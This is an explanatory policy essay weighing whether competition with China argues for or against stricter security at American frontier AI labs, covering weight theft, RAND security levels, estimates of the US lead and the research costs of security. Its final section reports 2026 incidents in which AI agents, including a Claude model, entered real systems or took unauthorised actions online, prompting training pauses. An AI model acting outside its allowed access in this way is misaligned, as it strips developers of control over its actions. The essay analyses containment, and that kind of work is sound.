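# Whether competition with China argues for or against stricter security at American frontier AI labs

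## What is being protected, from whom, and to what standard

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. People who shape AI policy in Washington mostly agree that the American labs should stay ahead, but they disagree about what that goal implies for security, meaning how tightly a lab guards its models and research against theft.

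One argument against stricter security is that it would slow American labs down. Vetting staff, limiting who may work with a model and moving work into isolated buildings all take time and money that would otherwise go into the next model, and a Chinese developer without those burdens gains ground. Others argue that the rivalry is a reason to make labs protect their models, even if that slows them down, because a lab may spend a year and a fortune on a model, and if Chinese intelligence then copies it, the lab has funded China's progress as well as America's. Two people who both want America ahead of China can therefore take opposite sides on the same security bill, because they make different guesses about how many months ahead America is, how many of those months security would use up, and how much a thief would gain.

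### Weights and the other things worth stealing

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever a user types in. A developer starts with random weights, runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. This process, called training, accounts for nearly all the expense. RAND (2024), the research organisation whose report on securing model weights supplied most of the vocabulary for this debate, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip used for training). It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

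Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive. The file can be copied without repeating any of the computation that produced it. According to RAND, anyone with a copy needs only the computing power to run the model (inference) and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture. Whoever has the copy can then run the model without the monitoring or restrictions that the lab applies to its customers.

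The size of the file also helps the defender. Terabytes are slow to move, and a lab can keep every copy on a few closely watched servers. RAND gave this as one of its reasons for focusing on weights.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for designing and training models, are much harder to protect because they sit in documents, in code and in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the 2024 work to such methods, reports that better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Yet a valuable method may come down to a few lines of code or a short explanation, and many engineers have to know it to do their jobs.

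A stolen weight file gives the thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method provides no model but can improve every one the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve any language model they were able to train. But a training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Methods also lose their value when rivals discover them independently, which can take weeks or years.

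Training data is a weaker candidate for protection because labs collect much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Model outputs are even harder to withhold, because a lab that sells access to a model has to give customers its outputs. A rival can then train its own model on those outputs, a practice known as distillation.

### RAND's grades of attacker and of protection

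Calling a lab "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore defined five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should withstand attackers of the same-numbered grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions and use them unchanged.

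| Attacker grade | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who typically fits | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also a lone insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
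| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and which one a lab faces depends as much on the attacker's priorities as on its nationality. The same intelligence service can mount both. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. It also cites testimony by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A lab worried about routine Chinese espionage should therefore consider SL4, but it needs SL5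 if it believes that Beijing ranks its model among the few most important targets in the world.

RAND's claims become more cautious as the levels rise. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. The levels rest on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and nobody has tested them against real state operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. It is therefore least certain how well the levels would work against the attackers that matter most in an argument about China.

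### What the higher levels demand

Most of SL1 and SL2 is ordinary good practice, and a lab at SL3 still looks like a well-run company. At SL3 the lab stores its weights centrally, reduces the number of people with access, lets those people use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and runs a programme to detect insiders who turn against it. Some of the experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others called so small a number unnecessary or unworkable.

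At SL4 the lab builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to get out, while a page of text takes a fraction of a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure too. Some called it extremely useful and cheap, and others called it ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. At SL4 the lab also vets its investors, tests employees' integrity from time to time, and puts preventing leaks above its other goals. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than SL3.

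At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the lab needs them for production use. Everyone who enters is supervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so if something breaks on the isolated network, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected labs to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

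These levels all concern weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, and a lab can reasonably be at different levels on the two, for instance the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods. The upper levels of their scale intrude further on employees' lives because the secrets are partly in employees' heads. The fourth level sets strict rules on foreign travel, requires employees to report certain relationships, and limits remote work to approved places. The fifth bans remote work on the protected methods and adds on-site living quarters.

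Since 2024 others have begun turning SL5 into a specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs, government specialists and data center operators. Although the group does not ask labs to adopt SL5 now, it wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

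The design has two layers. An isolated network, which may join several sites over encrypted links, holds a lab's research, training and internal use of its models. Within it, "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, contain every system that handles the weights directly. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs interactively there. Experiments and quick prototypes run in the wider network under looser rules. Each enclave has a physical cap on outgoing data, and people must carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out training a single model across several distant sites, and list the problem as an open question.

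Staff fall into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. The buildings follow government specifications for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with shielded walls, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Chips need protective features that manufacturers must design in before production, and current commercial chips fall short. The drafters doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and suggest that labs may need government help or new legal powers.

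The draft is written for a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by isolating its network than a company that depends on subscriptions would. *Security* (Thiergart 2025), an earlier conference talk by the task force's co-lead, left open whether labs could keep running models at all under SL5.

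RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models but do not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes (hardware that lets information pass in one direction only), and uses mathematical proof to check the most critical components. RAND says operators could build such a facility today from proven technology. This claim covers only facilities with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it does not reverse RAND's 2024 verdict. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the case for feasibility still rests on the components and not on a working site.

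### What the labs say they meet

None of this shows how well the labs protect their models now. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the labs' security levels were not public. She estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few advanced ones were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were far lower. She is well placed to guess because her group works with the labs' security staff, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security, and the estimate is more than a year old.

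The labs' public commitments are in their safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most such risk management remains voluntary.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a security standard depends on which attackers it covers. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic described the original principle as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a threshold of dangerous capability, the company would apply stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the model's weights. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version, describes one set of these safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, as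 protection against weight theft by non-state attackers. In May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the standard further by excluding sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It had previously excluded only state-compromised insiders who were highly sophisticated.

This leaves a gap below SL3 on RAND's scale as well as above it. RAND places insiders in OC3 and gives a senior member of the research team as its example. A lab could fully meet the ASL-3 standard and still be unable to claim SL3 against such a person, and the standard as ETO AGORA summarises it includes no claim about Chinese state operations. The similar numbering makes it easy to mistake ASL-3 for SL3.

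Official guidance is at an early stage. In July 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, released a first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 study from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that these buildings hold so much value in weights, algorithms and training data that their operators must plan for threats from capable states and sophisticated insiders.

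### Export controls

The United States also competes with China through export controls, which are American and allied limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The US Commerce Department introduced the main rules in October 2022, requiring sellers to obtain a licence, and Washington has since both tightened and loosened them. The reasoning is that a developer needs chips to train a model (training compute) and to run it for users (inference compute), so a shortage limits both how capable its models become and how widely it can use them. Chips are also physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border, which it cannot do with a copied file. A Chinese developer with stolen weights would not need the compute to train the model, but it would still need chips to run it.

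## What the American lead consists of and how large it is

The United States is far ahead of China in the number of AI chips it has. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the AI computing power of the Chinese labs. A lead can also mean that American models can do things that Chinese models cannot, that American businesses and agencies put AI to work faster, or that more of the world uses American models, and a country can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another.

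Whether American AI leads in worldwide use depends on the measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has monthly users, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the Chinese state press, reports that a Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, is the most used on OpenRouter, a platform where developers access models from many companies. It accounted for about 85 trillion tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure use) in 30 days. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who go directly to a lab, and revenue figures leave out everyone who runs a free model on their own machines.

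Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (May 2026) treats computing power as an input to everything else and ranks model capability as the most important front of the competition, because better models drive adoption and sales. It also warns that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster than democracies do.

Here, "the lead" means the lead in capability, measured as the number of months the best Chinese models will need to match what the best American models can do now. Because that time lies in the future, evaluators measure a past lag instead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) sets out the usual method. If a model released on date D scores S on a test, and a rival model first scored at least S on date T, the lag is D − T. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a widely used index, 3.4 months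 after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long Z.ai will need to gain the other nine points. A lag is a good estimate of the lead only while both sides improve at a similar, steady pace.

### Estimates from 2026

Three organisations have published systematic measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI (2026) used it to compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

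*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the results.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and tests models across several fields. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which gives each model an ability score based on overlapping sets of benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

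Others give a figure without showing how they reached it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave his to China Daily. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave another in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a congressional commission on China.

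| 2026 | Source | Comparison | Lag or lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Lohn | Chinese models and US leaders, no method given | About half a year |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| May | Anthropic | Top Chinese and US models, no method given | "At least several months" |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
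| June | Sacks, in Axios | The two countries, no method given | 6 to 9 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models of similar ability | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber (from release dates) |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Zhang, in China Daily | The two countries, no method given | 2 to 3 months |

It is harder to tell whether the lead is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025, so its July result showed a clear narrowing. A 16 October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on cyber. Epoch used its own index, so the higher figure does not prove that the gap had grown since July.

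By late November some of the trade press expected the American lead to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests a lag of up to nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese developers elsewhere in Asia and American labs had made their models harder to distil. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine months are a journalist's projection, and nobody had measured such a lag.

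Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, expresses the gap as a percentage, and its figures, by contrast, show the gap narrowing. It put China's performance shortfall at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% after DeepSeek's September release, according to China Daily. These percentages do not convert into months, and they vary greatly with the test. On the index that Tom's Hardware quotes, the best Chinese model scored 47 points in November and the best American model 65, a shortfall of 28%.

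### Why the estimates differ

The estimated size of the American lead depends most on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but on CAISI's selection it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Part of the reason is that older tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and has kept it private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions.

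CAISI has a stake in the outcome, since it evaluates Chinese models under a White House action plan and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. However, it committed to its benchmark suite in advance instead of picking tests by their results, and its findings have outside support. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post is by the people who run WeirdML, a private benchmark, and describes its data as imperfect.

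Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, can honestly be read as either close to the American frontier or well behind it. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat the stronger Fable 5. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the code behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 may well be close to the frontier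 at building web pages but far behind it at breaking into computers.

Several of the estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is only a stand-in for comparing China with America. This made little difference in Epoch's May data, because the highest-scoring Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was open. But Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed. If that continues, comparisons based on open models will make China look further behind than it is.

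Epoch AI's four-month estimate is also less certain than a single figure suggests. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. Taken alone, that range runs from slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week as Kimi K2.6. Epoch likens the average gap of eight index points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to close. Because models improve in jumps, the same gap in points can correspond to four months or eight.

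The third difficulty is that labs have models they do not sell. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. CAISI's July report is a rare official comparison that includes such a model. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80%, about the same as the publicly available GPT-5.5. On the browser exploits it scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A ranking of public models alone would therefore have shown nearly the right American lead in software engineering, but far too small a lead in exploits.

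No outsider can rank the models that labs use only internally. Epoch found that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months. The ChinaTalk essay adds two months, its writer's personal estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good private models too. Unreleased models matter most in a debate about theft because a spy inside a lab could take a model that no customer has yet seen.

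The best-supported estimate of the American lead in the general ability of released models is six to eight months. This range fits both of CAISI's evaluations and the average that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch, which rest on broader tests than the cyber results. Unreleased models probably add to the lead, but the public evidence cannot show how much.

Anthropic's more ambitious figure is for a lead that America does not yet have. The company argues that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, but it gives no calculation for this. IFP's work, as ChinaTalk reports it, lends some support to the lower end. IFP would expect the difference in computing power alone to give a lead of about 13 months, but it thinks distillation cuts that in half. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors.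 It asks for tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and the promotion of American AI abroad, but not for stronger protection of the labs' own weights.

### Whether both countries are running the same race

A lead measured in months matters most if both sides are trying to build the most capable model, and Lohn told the commission that they are not. In his account, American companies pursue the most capable systems regardless of cost, hoping to build AI that can replace large parts of the workforce and improve itself. Chinese companies compete for reach, with free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop. By this measure China is doing well, since its companies have overtaken American ones in open models. Lohn also points out that Beijing blocks American AI services and that, by April, China had bought none of the American chips that Washington had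 recently cleared for sale. These choices suggest that reaching the frontier first is not Beijing's only aim.

Prices partly support his view. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports in Spanish on a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The shop cost $48.99 to build with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. But GPT 5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, built the shop for $4.35. The Chinese price advantage is over America's most expensive models, and American labs can compete on price when they choose to.

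It is also unclear how far China has chosen to compete on the reach of its models rather than their capability. Anthropic says Chinese labs are trying to reach the frontier and falling short because they lack chips, and it cites Chinese executives who say the same. A developer that lacks the chips for the largest training runs has a strong reason to promote efficiency instead. If scarcity is the cause, Chinese labs would compete on capability again as soon as they got more chips or someone else's model. Lohn also thinks that China would still have reason to steal models while pursuing reach. He argues that the best models now give an advantage in hacking, and that because China cannot try Mythos for itself, it would have to steal the model to learn what it can do.

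The word "race" hides these differences because it implies a single course with a single finish. Anthropic is also wary of the word and prefers to describe an ongoing contest that neither side conclusively wins. A lead can still be valuable even if nobody finally wins. AISI treats the gap in cyber capabilities as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

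If Lohn is right, a security rule that delays an American flagship model by three months would set the United States back at the frontier but have little effect on the competition for reach, where customers care about price and running a model on their own servers. Perfect protection of that model's weights also would not win back a company that had left for a cheaper model. Anyone who cites the race for or against stricter security has to specify which of the two contests the months at stake would affect.

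## The argument that security slows American labs

The case against stricter security at American labs has three premises:

1. Strict security slows research.
2. Chinese labs do not slow down with it.
3. A few months decide who leads.

If all three hold, strict security helps China. How much it helps depends on the size of the slowdown and on whether it lasts. A lab that stops work for two weeks to install new controls loses only those two weeks, but a lab that keeps working at 90% of its old speed falls another 1.2 months behind its old schedule every year.

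### Who makes the argument

Most politicians and companies who make this argument are talking about AI regulation in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of their statements. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulations. Responding to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, David Sacks wrote that President Biden had hamstrung American companies with his order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that state AI laws could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security, and Google asked for federal rules to override such laws.

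These statements concern requirements such as licences, compulsory tests and disclosure, and some of the same people want AI guarded more closely. Vice President Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In the same speech he complained that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a closer partnership with the government on security. Readers therefore can't infer from these people's views on regulation what they think of a rule requiring labs to secure their model weights.

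It is harder to find a named person who says publicly that labs should forgo strict security because of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against that view in "Lock Down the Labs", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, but he attributes the view only to "some".

The people who describe the delays in most detail still want stricter security. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 forum post by a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that protection against states would slow research "a lot", but considers this a minimal sacrifice. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report and wants a national programme to make SL5 possible, accepts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that speed and security conflict. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, also concedes that the burden would be large. Campaigners for security have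 good reason to play down this burden, so their admissions are good evidence that it is real, though much weaker evidence of its size.

### What each measure costs in speed

The only available figure for the overall slowdown is 10%, which Aschenbrenner chose as an illustration. No lab appears to have published a comparison of its researchers' speed before and after a change in security. The evidence therefore consists of plausible ways that security could slow research and the judgement of people close to the work.

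Much of the delay would come from waiting. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes researchers who need approval before they run certain experiments or use certain tools, and who sit idle when a false alarm locks their workspace. AI researchers run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next. The post predicts that strict security would lengthen this cycle massively, but doesn't estimate by how much.

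*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race between an American and a Chinese lab, predicts that limits on outgoing data would slow a lab only slightly. The American lab closes many of its high-bandwidth connections after China steals a model, so that a similar theft would take more than three months. The scenario describes the penalty to the lab's progress as "relatively low". But *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, calls restricting these connections the main challenge in reaching the third level of protection for model weights. Neither claim is based on a measurement, but they could both be true if the restrictions are hard to introduce and slow work little once in place.

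How much security slows a lab also depends on what data the lab needs to send out. Under strict limits, a researcher may be unable to export much data from an experiment, in case the data reveal too much about the weights. The Apollo researcher expects this to be especially hard on interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. The limits would hamper training across several sites even more, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard physically caps outgoing data. They suggest that staff could carry updates between sites on storage devices once a day, but call the idea speculative. A lab that splits its training runs between distant sites might therefore have to redesign them, though one that trains each model in a single building might be slowed only a little.

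The draft would also delay the use of outside data, which labs would hold in an isolated area until software and human reviewers had checked it for material planted to corrupt a model. The draft acknowledges that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem, so nobody can yet say how long the checks would take.

Stricter security could slow labs by letting fewer researchers work with model weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that many people tend to have access to the weights because collecting data and training a large model take an immense effort from many teams. Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at the leading American labs worked with weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. He expected the labs to keep access broad through 2025 because they gained more from it than they would from tighter security. If he is right,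 the labs themselves think they would lose something by narrowing access. But they might also keep access broad out of habit, and their choice doesn't show how many months narrower access would delay them.

Stricter security may hurt research on making AI safe more than research on making it capable. According to the Apollo researcher, most promising safety work consists of probing the most intelligent model available to see how it responds, which requires many people to have access to it. Restricting access also means that staff get less help from their own newest model. In 2025 the post's author considered this loss small but expected it to become large once models match human researchers. Thiergart and colleagues propose looser rules outside the weight enclaves to limit such damage.

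Dividing a lab's staff into compartments stops them from discussing ideas with most of their colleagues and from using other teams' results. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic, arguing in Situational Awareness that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. He also points to trading firms that stay ahead even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation. Those firms show that a business can keep secrets and prosper, but not how much faster they would work if their staff talked freely.

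Dean forecasts a far deeper cut, with the number of people at the leading American lab who have access to its most important recent methods falling from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and then to 100. He thinks the lab can manage with so few because AI will by then be doing much of the research. His forecast is therefore weak evidence of how much the same cut would slow a lab whose researchers are still mostly human.

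**Vetting.** Background checks delay every new employee's start, and strict ones may exclude people a lab can't replace. Thiergart considers the US government's clearance process too slow for the industry and says that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens. She calls her numbers informal and gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where she estimates that perhaps 70% of the technical staff are East Asian, though this describes origin rather than citizenship. Abiri cites a firmer figure for the wider field, that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. Labs would therefore lose many more people under a ban on foreign citizens than under individual checks.

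Nobody has worked out how many people would fail or refuse such checks. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how labs can secure their staff when so many have ties abroad. Nevo wants the government to develop screening that takes hiring speed into account, and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.

**Isolated facilities** take the longest to build. Nevo expects smaller pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch, followed by full-scale SL5 data centers that would need tens of billions of dollars and government ownership. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. But a lab can keep working in its old buildings while it builds new ones, so the project need not set its work back by years. Nevo argues more generally that developing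 SL5 tools does not slow AI progress unless and until labs have to use them.

The delay begins when a lab starts moving its work to more secure systems. The SL5 Task Force wants the switch to take no more than six months. Dean assumes that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to bring a lab from the third security level to the fifth. Neither figure measures how much research would stop during the switch. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the government will eventually require such protection anyway, and that labs will lose more time if they have to introduce it all at once. If he is right, labs can't avoid part of the delay, and they will make it longer by waiting.

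Remote locations could make it harder to staff secure labs over the long term. Thiergart said in 2025 that top engineers would not want to move to data centers in the desert. The 2026 draft addresses this by allowing the isolated network to extend to secure offices in cities such as San Francisco.

**Diverted engineers.** Security also takes people away from other projects. RAND's SL5 measures include strong limits on outside software, and the Apollo researcher guesses that a full list of the programs in use at a frontier lab would be longer than his article. A lab could write its own replacements, but that takes engineers, and new tools with few users tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular ones. The lab could do all this work and still have weaker software for several years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which includes security among its main areas, says many of its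 goals will need large efforts across the company.

Abiri thinks industry exaggerates such burdens, and his examples come from regulation in other fields. In Britain, companies that tested financial products under the regulator's supervision reached the market 40% sooner than those using the standard process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. At IBM, common standards for recording where data came from cut the time for clearing outside data by 58%. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

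His examples show that a well-designed procedure is faster than a badly designed one, but not that it is faster than no procedure, which is the comparison that matters to a lab with few controls. Even the improved drug review takes longer than America's lead of six to eight months. A regulator's review also comes at one stage of a product's life, while limits on access and communication affect researchers every day. The importance of design does carry over to security. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call for "productivity-optimised" standards, although nobody has yet tested whether their draft meets that description.

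### What the pauses of 2026 add

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work did not meet its strengthened security requirements. This is the most direct recent example of security holding up research at a frontier lab. But outsiders cannot estimate the resulting delay, because they do not know how much of the work stopped or for how long.

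Two broader pauses followed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. If OpenAI had stopped all its training and China had continued at full speed, two weeks would have used up 6% to 8% of a six-to-eight-month lead. OpenAI stopped only part of its training, so the real loss was probably smaller.

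Both companies paused because of their own AI agents, not because of thieves. The agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had attacked or entered systems without permission. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes four incidents. In three, Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In the fourth, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

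These pauses should not be attributed entirely to security against China, because some of the remedies serve only to contain the models, that is, to keep them from acting outside the limits their developer has set. They do not protect the models from theft. In a later assessment, Anthropic treated the incidents as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had not behaved as their developer intended. It is removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour and expanding its alignment training, neither of which would stop a Chinese spy.

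Other measures serve both purposes. Thiergart and colleagues find that defences against misbehaving models overlap substantially with defences against hostile states. An isolated network, for example, makes it harder for a thief to get weights out and for an agent to reach the internet. If a lab needs such a network to control its own agents, it will bear most of the burden whatever China does, and only the extra measures against spies are relevant to the argument about the race. The pauses also show that weak controls can delay work, since both labs stopped after their controls had failed.

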